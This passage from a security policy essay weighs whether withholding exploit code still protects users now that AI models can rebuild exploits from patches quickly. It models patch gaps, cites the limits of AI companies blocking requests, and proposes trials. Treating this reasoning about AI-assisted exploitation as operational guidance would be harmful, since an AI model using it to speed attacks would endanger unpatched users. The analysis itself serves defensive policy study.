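One conclusion is that withholding now protects very little. If a serious attacker can rebuild an exploit within a day or two, withholding it mainly hinders defenders who need to test a patch or a detection rule. Anyday points out that security teams often assume a bug can wait if it has no public PoC. If that assumption is no longer reliable, they need tests sooner. Similar reasoning has led some developers to doubt embargoes too.

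The other conclusion is that the patch gap is more dangerous when exploits are easy to build, so defenders have more reason not to save attackers work. Pu and colleagues note that Linux fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions people use, and sometimes more than half a year. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, points out that some devices can't receive patches at all. Experts told Axios that for the next two to three years, attackers will gain from automation before defenders do.

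A small calculation shows what each side is assuming. Suppose an attacker needs a time *T* to build an exploit from a patch, and the patch gap lasts for a time *G*. If someone publishes an exploit along with the patch, the attacker can use it for the whole gap. If nobody does, the attacker loses a fraction

*T* / *G*

of the gap, or all of it if *T* is longer than *G*.

For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait between a public fix and its release was 19 days. An attacker who needed a month would have missed that window completely, but one who needs two days misses only about 11% of it, so withholding has lost most of its value against the faster attacker. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so a two-day delay covers 29% of the time between updates. Faster updates make a short delay more useful, at least for people who install them promptly.

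For someone who can't or won't build an exploit from a patch, *T* is effectively infinite, and withholding the exploit works as well as it ever did. Epoch tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but its researchers are hardly typical of that group. They knew what to ask for, built a place to test the attacks and persisted through a lot of preliminary work. If someone posted one of the finished attacks, every later attacker would save that effort and the $1,000.

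How much withholding slows attackers also depends on what is withheld. Once the fix is public, a test that only causes a crash saves an attacker with a capable model perhaps a few dollars and less than an hour. A working exploit saves much more, judging by the Windows prices, and some attackers could never produce one themselves. So once a patch is out, the evidence weakens the case for hiding crash tests much more than the case for hiding finished exploits. For a missing permission check, the test is nearly the same as the attack, but hiding it may not delay attackers much, because someone who understands the patch may need only a few more steps.

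Before a fix is public, attackers have no patch to work from. They might find the bug independently, as the duplicate reports to open-source projects show, but a leaked PoC would remove the need to search. None of these experiments justifies publishing a PoC that early.

When an AI company blocks a request, it withholds its model's help as well as a particular piece of code. Losing that help matters little for work that weaker models can do, as Anthropic found when it retested the disputed patch demonstration. It matters more for work that only the newest models can do, but probably not for long. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Barry gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on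 cyber*. Half a year is enough time to patch many bugs, though these estimates come from benchmarks and are only a rough guide to how long a block keeps a new ability from attackers.

### Evidence that could settle the question

A laboratory trial could measure how much each artifact helps. Researchers could give people with little security experience the same open-weight model and patches, on isolated machines. One group would get nothing else, a second would also get a crash test, and a third would also get a finished exploit. If the second group succeeded about as often and as quickly as the first, withholding crash tests would do little to protect users. If only the third group succeeded, ready-made code would still matter a great deal. A simpler first step would be to repeat the experiment by Xiao and colleagues with the regression tests included.

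Such a trial couldn't show what real attackers choose to do. To find out, a large project could randomly choose which crash tests to publish with the patch and which to hold back for two weeks, then use honeypots to count attacks. The main weakness of the older studies is that serious bugs were more likely to have public code, and random assignment would remove that bias. The project would need to include many bugs, since attackers exploit only a small share of them. It could use only tests it would be willing to publish anyway.

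Investigators could also check how closely the code used in ordinary attacks resembles public PoCs. If most of it is copied and attacks increase sharply once a PoC appears, withholding the PoC still slows attackers. If attacks are just as common before the PoC appears and the code differs each time, attackers are probably writing their own exploits.

Somebody also needs to measure what defenders lose when a PoC is withheld. Useful figures would include how many faulty patches an early test catches and how much sooner security teams can detect an attack when they have the PoC. Without these figures, even a precise estimate of how far withholding slows attackers isn't enough to judge whether the delay is worth the loss to defenders.

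### Pathogens and toxic chemicals

These results don't transfer to biology or chemistry. A finished exploit is a file that can do harm as soon as someone runs it, and GLM 5.3 could write an attack, then test and revise it on a computer until it worked. A model can suggest a dangerous molecule just as quickly, as the 2022 drug-discovery demonstration showed, but someone with the right materials and skill still has to make it. A failed attempt can use up weeks and scarce supplies, and buying more may attract attention.

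The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a lack of materials and skill can limit the harm from an attack without preventing it. The cult had trained scientists and plenty of money, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The nerve agent it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was impure but still killed more than a dozen people.

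A patch also shows attackers where the bug is. A vaccine or a chemical detector usually doesn't show anyone how to make the weapon it protects against, so withholding those details can slow attackers for years.

AI could lower the skill barrier if it becomes good at guiding people through laboratory work or at running automated laboratories. Researchers would have to measure this by watching people or machines do the work, because they can't infer it from the price of a Firefox exploit.
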